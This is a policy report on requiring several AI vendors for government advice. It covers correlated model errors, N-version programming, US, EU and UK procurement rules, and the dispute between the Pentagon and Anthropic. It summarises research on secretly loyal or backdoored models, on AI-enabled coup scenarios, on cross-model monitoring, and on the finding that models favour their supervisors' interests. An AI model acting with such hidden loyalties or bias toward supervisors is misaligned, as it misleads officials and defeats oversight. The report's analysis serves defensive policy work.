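# Requiring diverse AI advisers when few companies build them: multi-vendor procurement and market concentration

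## What a diversity mandate is and why governments might want one

A diversity mandate is a rule that an institution must use several different AI systems for a given kind of advice or decision. Most people who propose one have governments in mind, especially the military and security services, where a confident wrong answer could help start a war. They expect a hidden flaw in one system to show up when a second system gives a different answer. That works only if the systems make different mistakes, and there are few systems to choose from because only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, build models at or near the best general capability available.

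Suppose an official has reports that a rival's troops are moving toward a border, and she wants to know whether an attack is coming. She asks three AI systems from three companies, and all three say yes. How much more should that convince her than a single yes?

Suppose, using invented figures, that one unexplained troop movement in twenty precedes an attack, that each system recognises a real attack nine times in ten, and that each raises a false alarm in one harmless case in ten. A yes from one system then raises the probability of an attack from 5 percent to about 32 percent. If the three systems make their mistakes independently, three yeses raise it to about 97 percent. If they always err on the same cases, it stays at 32 percent, because the second and third answers add no information. The official sees the same three answers either way. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, which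 is about teams of AI agents, recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a potential red flag, and an unexplained troop movement is both.

Nominal diversity here means the number of different vendors or model names in use, and the official has three. She needs effective diversity, the degree to which the systems fail on different questions. Where it is low, she risks a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail together from a shared cause. That cause might be a body of military history that all three developers used in training, or a doctored report that she pasted into all three prompts. No choice of vendors will protect her from the doctored report.

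The same gap turns up outside government. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person who applies to several lenders and seems to have several chances at a loan. If the lenders' models misjudge the same people, the applicant has closer to one chance. Not everyone thinks such sameness is bad overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and they find that considerations of personal agency count both for and against it. But they write mainly about hiring, where many employers each make their own decision. The official is collecting several opinions on one decision, so a second opinion that always matches the first is no use to her.

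She also put the same question to several models and compared the answers, which is called parallel use. Having several suppliers does not guarantee parallel use. A government can hold contracts with three suppliers of the same service at once (multi-vendor procurement) while different ministries use different models and nobody compares the answers.

### Programs written apart that failed together

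Software engineers tried the underlying idea decades before language models. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, separate programmers write N programs from one specification, all N run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output as correct. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with a task close to the official's: deciding from radar echoes whether an object is a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program and were told not to discuss it with each other. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases.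 Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

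Splitting the work between two universities did not prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. They cautioned that the programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and the result holds for one application. They concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that the method never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a related conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software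 Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

This evidence doesn't come from language models, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that separately built models fail independently. Even when people shared only a specification and some textbooks, the fact that they worked separately was poor evidence that their work would fail in different ways.

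The older systems could also make use of disagreement because they had a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson report that when two programs controlling Swedish railway signals disagreed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement between the two programs that ran the slats and flaps disconnected the system, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. With troops at a border, the official may have no safe state, because standing down could be as dangerous as mobilising, so a split answer can at most send the official back to the evidence.

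### Three purposes that pull apart

People who call for several suppliers often have different troubles in mind, and an arrangement that cures one may leave the others untouched.

The most familiar reason for a diversity mandate is continuity. A supplier can go bankrupt, raise its prices or refuse to allow some uses of its product, and a customer with no alternative has to accept it. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because leaving it would cost too much or take too long. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon made agreements with AI companies in May 2026 partly to prevent lock-in. According to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), the Pentagon learned not to rely on one provider from a conflict with the developer Anthropic. A contract with a second supplier gives the buyer an alternative and more bargaining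 power. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run, protects the buyer in a different way, because the supplier cannot easily take back a copy that the government already holds.

A second worry is that somebody has tampered with the adviser. IAPS's *AI Integrity* ranks such tampering by sophistication. The least sophisticated kind is systematic ideological bias, which ordinary testing finds fairly easily. Backdoors come next, in which a trigger phrase sets off the bad behaviour. The most sophisticated kind is a secret loyalty, in which a model works persistently for an attacker's interests without needing a trigger. If the head of one company wanted a war and had shaped that company's model to recommend it, the official's other two systems might advise against it, and the disagreement would give her a reason to look harder. *How much should we worry about secretly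 loyal AIs?*, an essay of May 2026, gives this as one reason for optimism, since secret loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies and one company's model can therefore check another's. Ordinary blind spots that the models share matter little for this purpose, provided that the same party hasn't corrupted all of them. But the official has to compare the models' answers on the question that matters, because a disloyal model could behave impeccably on a thousand routine queries.

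Two things could defeat that check. One is common pressure on the developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch has enormous leverage over the labs and also houses the only agencies in a position to monitor models for secret loyalties. Three vendors under the same pressure might all give in to it, which is why the foundation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch. The other is a bias that models might share without anyone planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories and found that their recommendations tended to favor the personal interests of whoever supervised them, without any instruction to do so. The tendency was stronger when a model reported to a chief executive than when it reported to the board or an external auditor. The tests used company settings.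 If the same thing happens in a ministry, three systems from three firms might all tell an official who would gain from a crisis that the crisis is real, and comparing their answers would not expose the bias.

The remaining risk is plain error, in which the models misread the evidence even though no one has tampered with anything and every supplier is willing to serve. The remedy is to use systems whose errors are independent. This is the hardest requirement for the market to meet, because the systems must actually fail on different questions.

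Suppose now that the official's government has two suppliers instead of three. If one withdraws its model in the middle of the crisis, her office can switch to the other by the afternoon, which preserves continuity. But suppose both models mistake a routine exercise for an invasion because they learned from similar accounts of past invasions. The second supplier then gives her no protection against the mistake, and comparing the two models may make her more confident in it. Seeking continuity can even work against independence of errors. A replacement is easiest to adopt when it behaves much like the model it replaces, so a buyer who cares only about switching has some reason to prefer suppliers with similar systems.

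### The proposals so far

The fullest argument for several suppliers comes from Forethought, a research group concerned with the second worry. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) is about the possibility that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. Coups have always needed people, including soldiers, who can refuse to take part. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants would remove that check if they obeyed one person, openly or in secret. The researchers worry most about company leaders. A chief executive whose staff had been replaced by obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to its successor until some of these systems reached the armed forces. An auditor with weaker AI than the company's might never detect the secret loyalty.

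Forethought concludes from this that developers should not build military AI using a single provider. If several companies supply autonomous weapons and one has subverted its products, that share of the arsenal should be too small to carry out a coup. The researchers add that different AI projects must supply the models that design and pilot the weapons, because if several weapons makers all used one project's models to design their systems, that project could subvert them all. Any diversity mandate would need the same condition. It would therefore have to cover model lineage, meaning the earlier models, training data and teacher models from which a model was derived, which can't be determined by counting the contractors.

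Diversity might also let AI systems check each other. Forethought expects that where several projects have similar capabilities, their systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings and limit the harm from one project's disloyal models. If one project pulls far ahead, however, no other project's models can follow what its systems are doing. Forethought also expects the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rise.

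Forethought's rule covers weapons and the models that go into them. The closest its report comes to discussing advice is a fictional scenario in which a military has several AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. A few officers hack that system and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already settled. Having several advisers available didn't prevent this because most people preferred the same one. That is a strong reason for a mandate to govern use as well as purchase, though staff will resist a rule that makes them consult a worse system alongside a better one.

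The researchers are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, far beyond the systems of early 2025. They call their rules preliminary, say they are significantly uncertain about which would work best, and warn that overcautious rules could reduce productivity so much that leaders would find them easy to discard. They also concede that a single centralised project might be safer in some respects, because it could reduce racing between developers and tighten security against theft. Their case against relying on one provider is strongest where the danger is an AI that secretly serves someone. They do not try to show that models from separate projects would make different mistakes.

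*AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay posted two months later on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, focuses more on plain error. It proposes "ensemble governance", in which officials would base critical analyses on the combined outputs of several diverse models and a human would stay accountable for the result. National security, the courts and essential infrastructure would face the strictest standards for architectural diversity and independent verification, while less critical uses would face lighter ones. Cities or states could run pilots before the federal government tried the approach. The essay also includes a version of the official's predicament. In it, several governments' AI systems, built alike and tuned on overlapping diplomatic texts, all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and human leaders who are used to good advice do not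 question the conclusion. prue calls the scenario "somewhat absurd and imperfect".

In the essay, prue argues that the leading models share core architecture, training data and tuning methods, so their failures may coincide. If so, an ensemble of leading models would have the same problem that ensemble governance is meant to solve. prue's answer is a wider portfolio, in which smaller, specialised systems are used alongside the large general ones. That could help, but prue offers no way to measure whether such a portfolio is diverse enough, and a specialised system adapted from a leading model could have the same faults as that model.

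Official texts have so far concentrated on continuity and competition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives agencies 120 days to revise procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. It also orders them to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system on which a mission depends. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen interprets the onboarding of rival vendors as a hedge against any single company becoming a choke point. The memorandum's public text does not require an agency to put the same question to two models. Another clause could reduce the number of vendors, because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies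 that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025), a bill, would make the Pentagon hold a competition for each purchase of a foundation model, the type of large, general-purpose model that underlies most AI products, but each competition could still have only one winner.

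Research on forecasting and finance comes closer to a rule about correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors correlate across different companies' models and suggests that regulators might require diversity assessments when several organisations use AI for parallel risk assessments. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) tentatively proposes a correlation ceiling of 0.5 for banks and other institutions whose failure would endanger the financial system. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper calls for further empirical validation of the number, and nobody has shown that it would suit military advice. Still, such a ceiling targets effective diversity directly, which a minimum number of vendors cannot do.

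A diversity mandate would be hard to enforce. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), which proposes that financial firms report a "model diversity ratio", acknowledges that measuring sameness in real time requires access to proprietary model internals. It also cites a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that overly prescriptive diversity mandates could increase sameness by narrowing the range of algorithms that firms may use. For example, if a government certified three designs for military advice, every vendor might be building one of those three within a few years.

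## What procurement rules against lock-in require

The main American rules against vendor lock-in protect an agency's freedom to leave a supplier but don't require it to consult more than one. An agency could send every question to one AI model and still comply, as long as it could replace that model at a bearable cost. The European Union also requires cloud providers to support customers who use several services at the same time, but the customer decides whether to do so.

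### What the budget office asks of agencies

The broadest American rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". That memo replaced *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), which the Biden administration had issued about six months earlier with much the same aim. In the earlier memo, Young (2024) also required steps against lock-in and wanted agencies to support a "diverse, competitive, and resilient" federal marketplace for AI. "Diverse" there means that many companies should be able to sell to the government. An agency could support such a market while consulting only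 one model itself.

Under M-25-22, agencies' obligations get firmer between market research and the contract. During market research, agencies should use product demonstrations to look for anything that would make a vendor expensive to leave. When they invite bids, they "should" express an interest in proposals that reduce lock-in. In the contract itself, they "must" include terms on lock-in, though they can choose which. The memo's examples are knowledge transfer from the vendor, portability of data and models, government rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on how to move the agency's data and what access the agency will keep.

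The memo addresses the risk that changing vendors could become "cost-prohibitive", but it sets no deadline for a switch, so an agency that needed a year might comply as easily as one that needed a month. Portability is also limited when the adviser is a closed model, because the agency can take its documents, its prompts and the answers it received, but not the model. Staff will have to learn the replacement's different behavior and errors.

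Some of the pricing guidance could help an agency that wants two models. In a footnote, Vought lists practices that agencies can, but don't have to, reward when they score bids. These include avoiding minimum spends, exclusive discounts and other arrangements that concentrate spending on one vendor. Such discounts make a second subscription look wasteful.

The testing rules are more promising. Agencies must test the systems that vendors offer them, as far as practicable, and any independent evaluation must use data that the agency has defined. These data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to them. An agency that tested three rival models this way could record which questions each one got wrong, then calculate error correlation, which measures how far two models' mistakes fall on the same questions. M-25-22 does not require this calculation,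 but since the agency has to run the tests anyway, adding it would probably be the cheapest way to make the memo serve diversity as well as continuity.

These rules would probably not help the official with troops near her border. The memo exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. M-24-18 had the same two exemptions. The president's national security memorandum of June 2026 covers the exempted agencies and systems instead, but it calls for several vendors without calling for their systems to give different answers. The most detailed instructions on avoiding lock-in therefore apply to benefits offices and tax collectors, while the proposals for diversity are mostly about war and coups.

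### A clause that binds the seller

A memo instructs only agencies, so the government needs contract terms to bind companies. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, wrote a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) set out how an agency could leave a vendor. Contractors would have to use open data formats and standard interfaces, and avoid proprietary technology that creates dependence on one vendor. They would also have to give agencies tools to export all their inputs and outputs, including uploaded documents and past conversations. The export would have to be complete enough to rebuild the data in a separate system.

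The draft also addressed changes of model under the same vendor, which M-25-22 hardly covers. Before retiring a model, a contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use it alongside its successor for at least 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was a minor one. During that time an agency could put the same question to both models, which is the closest any of these American texts comes to parallel use. But the two models would usually come from the same developer and share much of their lineage, so they are unlikely to make independent errors, and the overlap ends when the old model is retired.

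A paragraph near the end of GSA's draft let an agency and its contractor agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise the terms on intellectual property, privacy, portability and model changes. An agency in a hurry could therefore have given up its protection against lock-in. The paragraph did not let them revise the rule that contractors use only American AI, or the rules on ideological bias.

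GSA published a revised draft in June and invited comments. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would proceed to formal rulemaking or take a quicker route. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the revision kept the portability rules and the overlap between old and new models. It applied only to large language models, where the March draft had covered AI systems in general. It also expanded contractors' duties to give notice of changes, which now included 30 days' warning before discontinuing or replacing any model and immediate notice of an emergency change.

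The March draft would have required the contractor to let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. Both drafts barred a model from refusing a request because of the contractor's own discretionary policies, although neither would have made a developer retrain a model or change its weights. This ban would have ruled out some usage limits of the kind at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It is also an alternative to having several suppliers, because an agency has less reason to pay for a second supplier if the first cannot refuse. Without a second supplier, the agency loses whatever protection against error that supplier would have brought.

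GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a deviation serves as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which had not yet been scheduled. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. The clause doesn't apply to a model that a contractor uses only on its internal systems.

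The final clause still deals with replacement models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure, which combines notice of a model change, access to the successor, and tests that the buyer runs. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, and the final text goes further by letting the agency suspend use at any time. An agency may hesitate to use that power if it would lose its only adviser, but a second model already in service would let it carry on working. Yet the clause places its duties on contractors, so an agency with one model only has to put the clause in its contract to comply.

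### Competition at the point of purchase

Some members of Congress want to act earlier, when the Pentagon chooses a supplier. The House bill on defence competition has a Senate counterpart, S. 1775, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. It covers suppliers of cloud computing, data infrastructure and foundation models whose Pentagon contracts have reached $50 million in any of the previous five fiscal years. If enacted, the bill would require the Pentagon to buy from them through competitive awards, keep exclusive rights to its own data, and give priority to interoperability and to technology that works across several clouds.

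Even if Congress passed the bill, an agency that relied on one model would comply with it. If ten Pentagon offices each held an honest competition and judged the bids by similar tests, they might well all choose the same model. The bill's preference for several clouds wouldn't prevent this, because a developer can offer one model on all of them. An office with three cloud providers might then get the same wrong answer through all three.

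### Rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave their provider. As adopted, the Act lets a provider require at most two months' notice, after which it must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if the shorter deadline is technically unfeasible. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching. An AI model sold as a cloud service probably falls under the Act's broad definition of a data processing service. If so, an agency that relies on one model but could replace it in about three months would be in the position that the switching rules are meant to create.

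Here too, customers who switch providers cannot take the model with them, because the data they can export exclude the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. But Article 34 of the Act, which has no equivalent in the American texts, applies several of the switching duties to providers whose customers use services in parallel. During parallel use, a provider may charge these customers no more than its own costs for moving data out, which would lower the price of consulting two models. However, the Act uses "in-parallel" loosely, so a customer who stores files with one company and runs calculations with another qualifies without comparing answers from two models. The Act also does not require any customer to use services in parallel.

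The UK government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* are softer, advising public bodies to avoid vendor lock-in and "black box" algorithms. A department that used only one model would be following the advice on lock-in if it could readily replace that model.

| Text | Status | Ability to switch | Competition at award | Parallel use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vought's memo, M-25-22 | In force for most agencies, but not for national security systems | Required, through contract terms that the agency chooses | Encouraged | Not required |
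| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In force since October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow | Data export and overlap with a successor model in both drafts | Not its subject | Not required |
| S. 1775 | Bill | Would give priority to interoperability | Would require it for large suppliers | Not required |
| EU Data Act | In force | Required of cloud providers, with deadlines | Not its subject | Providers must support it, but customers need not do it |
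| UK guidelines | Advice | Recommended | Left to general procurement law | Not required |

### Rules that shrink the pool

An agency's ability to switch also depends on how many models other rules allow it to use, including rules about where a model comes from. Vought declares it federal policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". In its March draft, GSA turned that preference into a ban on any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the ban could have excluded an American product with a single foreign component.

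In June GSA went back to a preference for US models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a new duty to "maximize" the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. GSA also began to accept incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components and published research, if they created no security risk. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the shift towards judging foreign ownership by risk. The final clause relaxed the foreign-control terms further for fully open models, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights.

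In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, Congress orders the department to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its systems. The act also requires a common framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses.

The worry about tampering is a respectable reason for such exclusions. GSA asked commenters whether the June draft dealt adequately with foreign control of a model, since someone could covertly alter the model and so affect government decisions while the contract stayed in the same hands. A foreign model might well make different mistakes from an American one, which a buyer who wants independent errors would value, but that buyer also has to consider whether some of those mistakes would be deliberate.

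Security approval is a less visible limit on switching suppliers. Under M-25-22, any AI system that an agency operates as an information system, or that a company operates for it, needs an authorisation to operate from a suitable official before use. The June draft of the clause also required advance notice of any planned change in a service's status under FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services. An agency can therefore switch only to suppliers that already have approval or could get it in time. Even if it can export all its data, it might have no authorised system to move the data to. An auditor assessing whether an agency can switch should ask it to name an authorised replacement, and should give less weight to the portability terms in its contract.

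Compliance can also put companies off bidding. PSC asked GSA to reduce the burden of the June draft and to phase the clause in. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but said several areas could still make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public sector market. Trade groups have an interest in lighter rules, so this is weak evidence that suppliers will leave. But the worry is reasonable for small developers, which have fewer lawyers and fewer federal contracts to spread the cost over. If they stay away, the market loses the suppliers most likely to have built something unusual.

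### Rules that could make models more alike

Some rules concern the content of AI models' output. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order to keep the government from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". In December 2025 the budget office issued a memo on what it called unbiased AI principles. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and required agencies to revise their procurement policies.

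The two principles are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The March draft of the clause required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system was truthful on factual questions, acknowledged uncertainty, and acted as a neutral, nonpartisan tool. It also barred them from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in the system's outputs. The June draft named methods covered by this ban, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model) and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model). If an agency terminated the contract because a contractor had not fixed a breach after written notice, the contractor would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system, up to a cap.

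These terms could reduce diversity even if every official applied them in good faith. Neutrality on a contested question is partly a matter of opinion, and here the customer's opinion decides who keeps the contract. Each vendor therefore has a reason to adjust its model towards answers the customer will accept, and three vendors that do this may end up giving similar answers. The March draft would have strengthened this incentive by letting the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" against benchmarks it need not disclose, and pass the results to the contractor to support corrections. If all the vendors corrected their models against one benchmark, they would be moving towards the same target. This argument is based on incentives, and GSA's texts contain no measurement that would confirm or refute it.

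GSA's final clause drops much of this language, including the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of unbiased AI principles, Will reported. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may still test for ideological content and ask for documents about the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the shorter text was less open to political use but still left some room for an official to try "to force the hand of a vendor".

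The two drafts' ban on refusals would also have made the models more alike. Developers set different limits on what their products may do, so when one model refuses an official's request and another gives her a detailed plan, she learns that someone thought the request dangerous. Without the developers' discretionary policies, she would get three plans. Some of the difference would have survived, because the drafts would not have required developers to retrain models that had learned to refuse.

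Defenders of common rules can reply that models meeting the same minimum standard can still differ. Two models can both prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty, yet be wrong about different things. Some common rules also make diversity easier to use. To put one question to three models, an official needs systems that accept the same documents and return comparable answers, which open formats and standard interfaces provide. Knight and Leveson could compare their students' programs only because the students all worked to one specification. Vought also encourages agencies to describe the results they want and to avoid overly limiting requirements about the work itself, which leaves vendors free to use different designs.

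The reply is convincing for data formats and for most security rules, because exporting records in an open format or passing a security review does not make a model more likely to give the same answers as its competitors about troop movements. It is less convincing for neutrality, because that standard applies to the answers. Pressure on how a model discusses domestic politics might leave its military judgement unaffected, or it might affect that too. An estimate that a rival country does not intend to attack may also be politically unwelcome, and a developer that has learned to avoid displeasing a large customer might carry that caution into its next model. An agency could test for this by asking the government and commercial versions of several companies' models the same factual questions. If the government versions shared more wrong answers with one another than the commercial versions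 did, the common rules would be a likely cause.

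## How the Pentagon came to contract with several AI developers

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had contracts with four frontier AI developers when it fell out with one of them, Anthropic, in early 2026. Of the four companies' models, only Anthropic's Claude was working on the department's classified networks, and replacing it took about seven months. Officials then promised never to depend on one AI company again. The reasons they gave for wanting several suppliers had little to do with using one model to catch another's mistakes.

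### Four contracts, but one model to a network

By July 2025 the department had made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The four started from very different positions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Both facts are undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits. Anthropic had also gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. Analysts used Claude to sort and study classified intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the contractor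 Palantir.

The other developers got none of this from a contract alone. According to Defense One, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that he could not easily turn on a few other models because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

The department's unclassified portal had the same weakness. GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025, was meant to bring AI models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini went live first, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), and Claude never did. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the portal. A blind spot peculiar to Gemini could have misled any of them, and they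 had no rival model on the portal to check its answers against.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

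Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions partly by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a surveillance system built on it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it wanted one without these limits.

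The department said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability. Amodei replied that Anthropic's restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a 4 December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record link this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the question had made him doubt whether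 the software would keep working.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from". Other vendors existed, but the department did not yet have many on its classified networks. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

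Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

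### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

The older law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under that law on 27 August 2026. She accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company due process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after the president's and Hegseth's announcements, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could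 not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only ground specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under it. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under this law without any bad motive, because the definition covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever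 it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the department's motive, concluding that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law was aimed at deceptive, intentionally subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed briefs on Anthropic's side, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. After the San Francisco decision, Thayer, who had filed a brief for the department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty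 a military faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

The two rulings can stand together because they apply different definitions, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed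 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Seven months to change models

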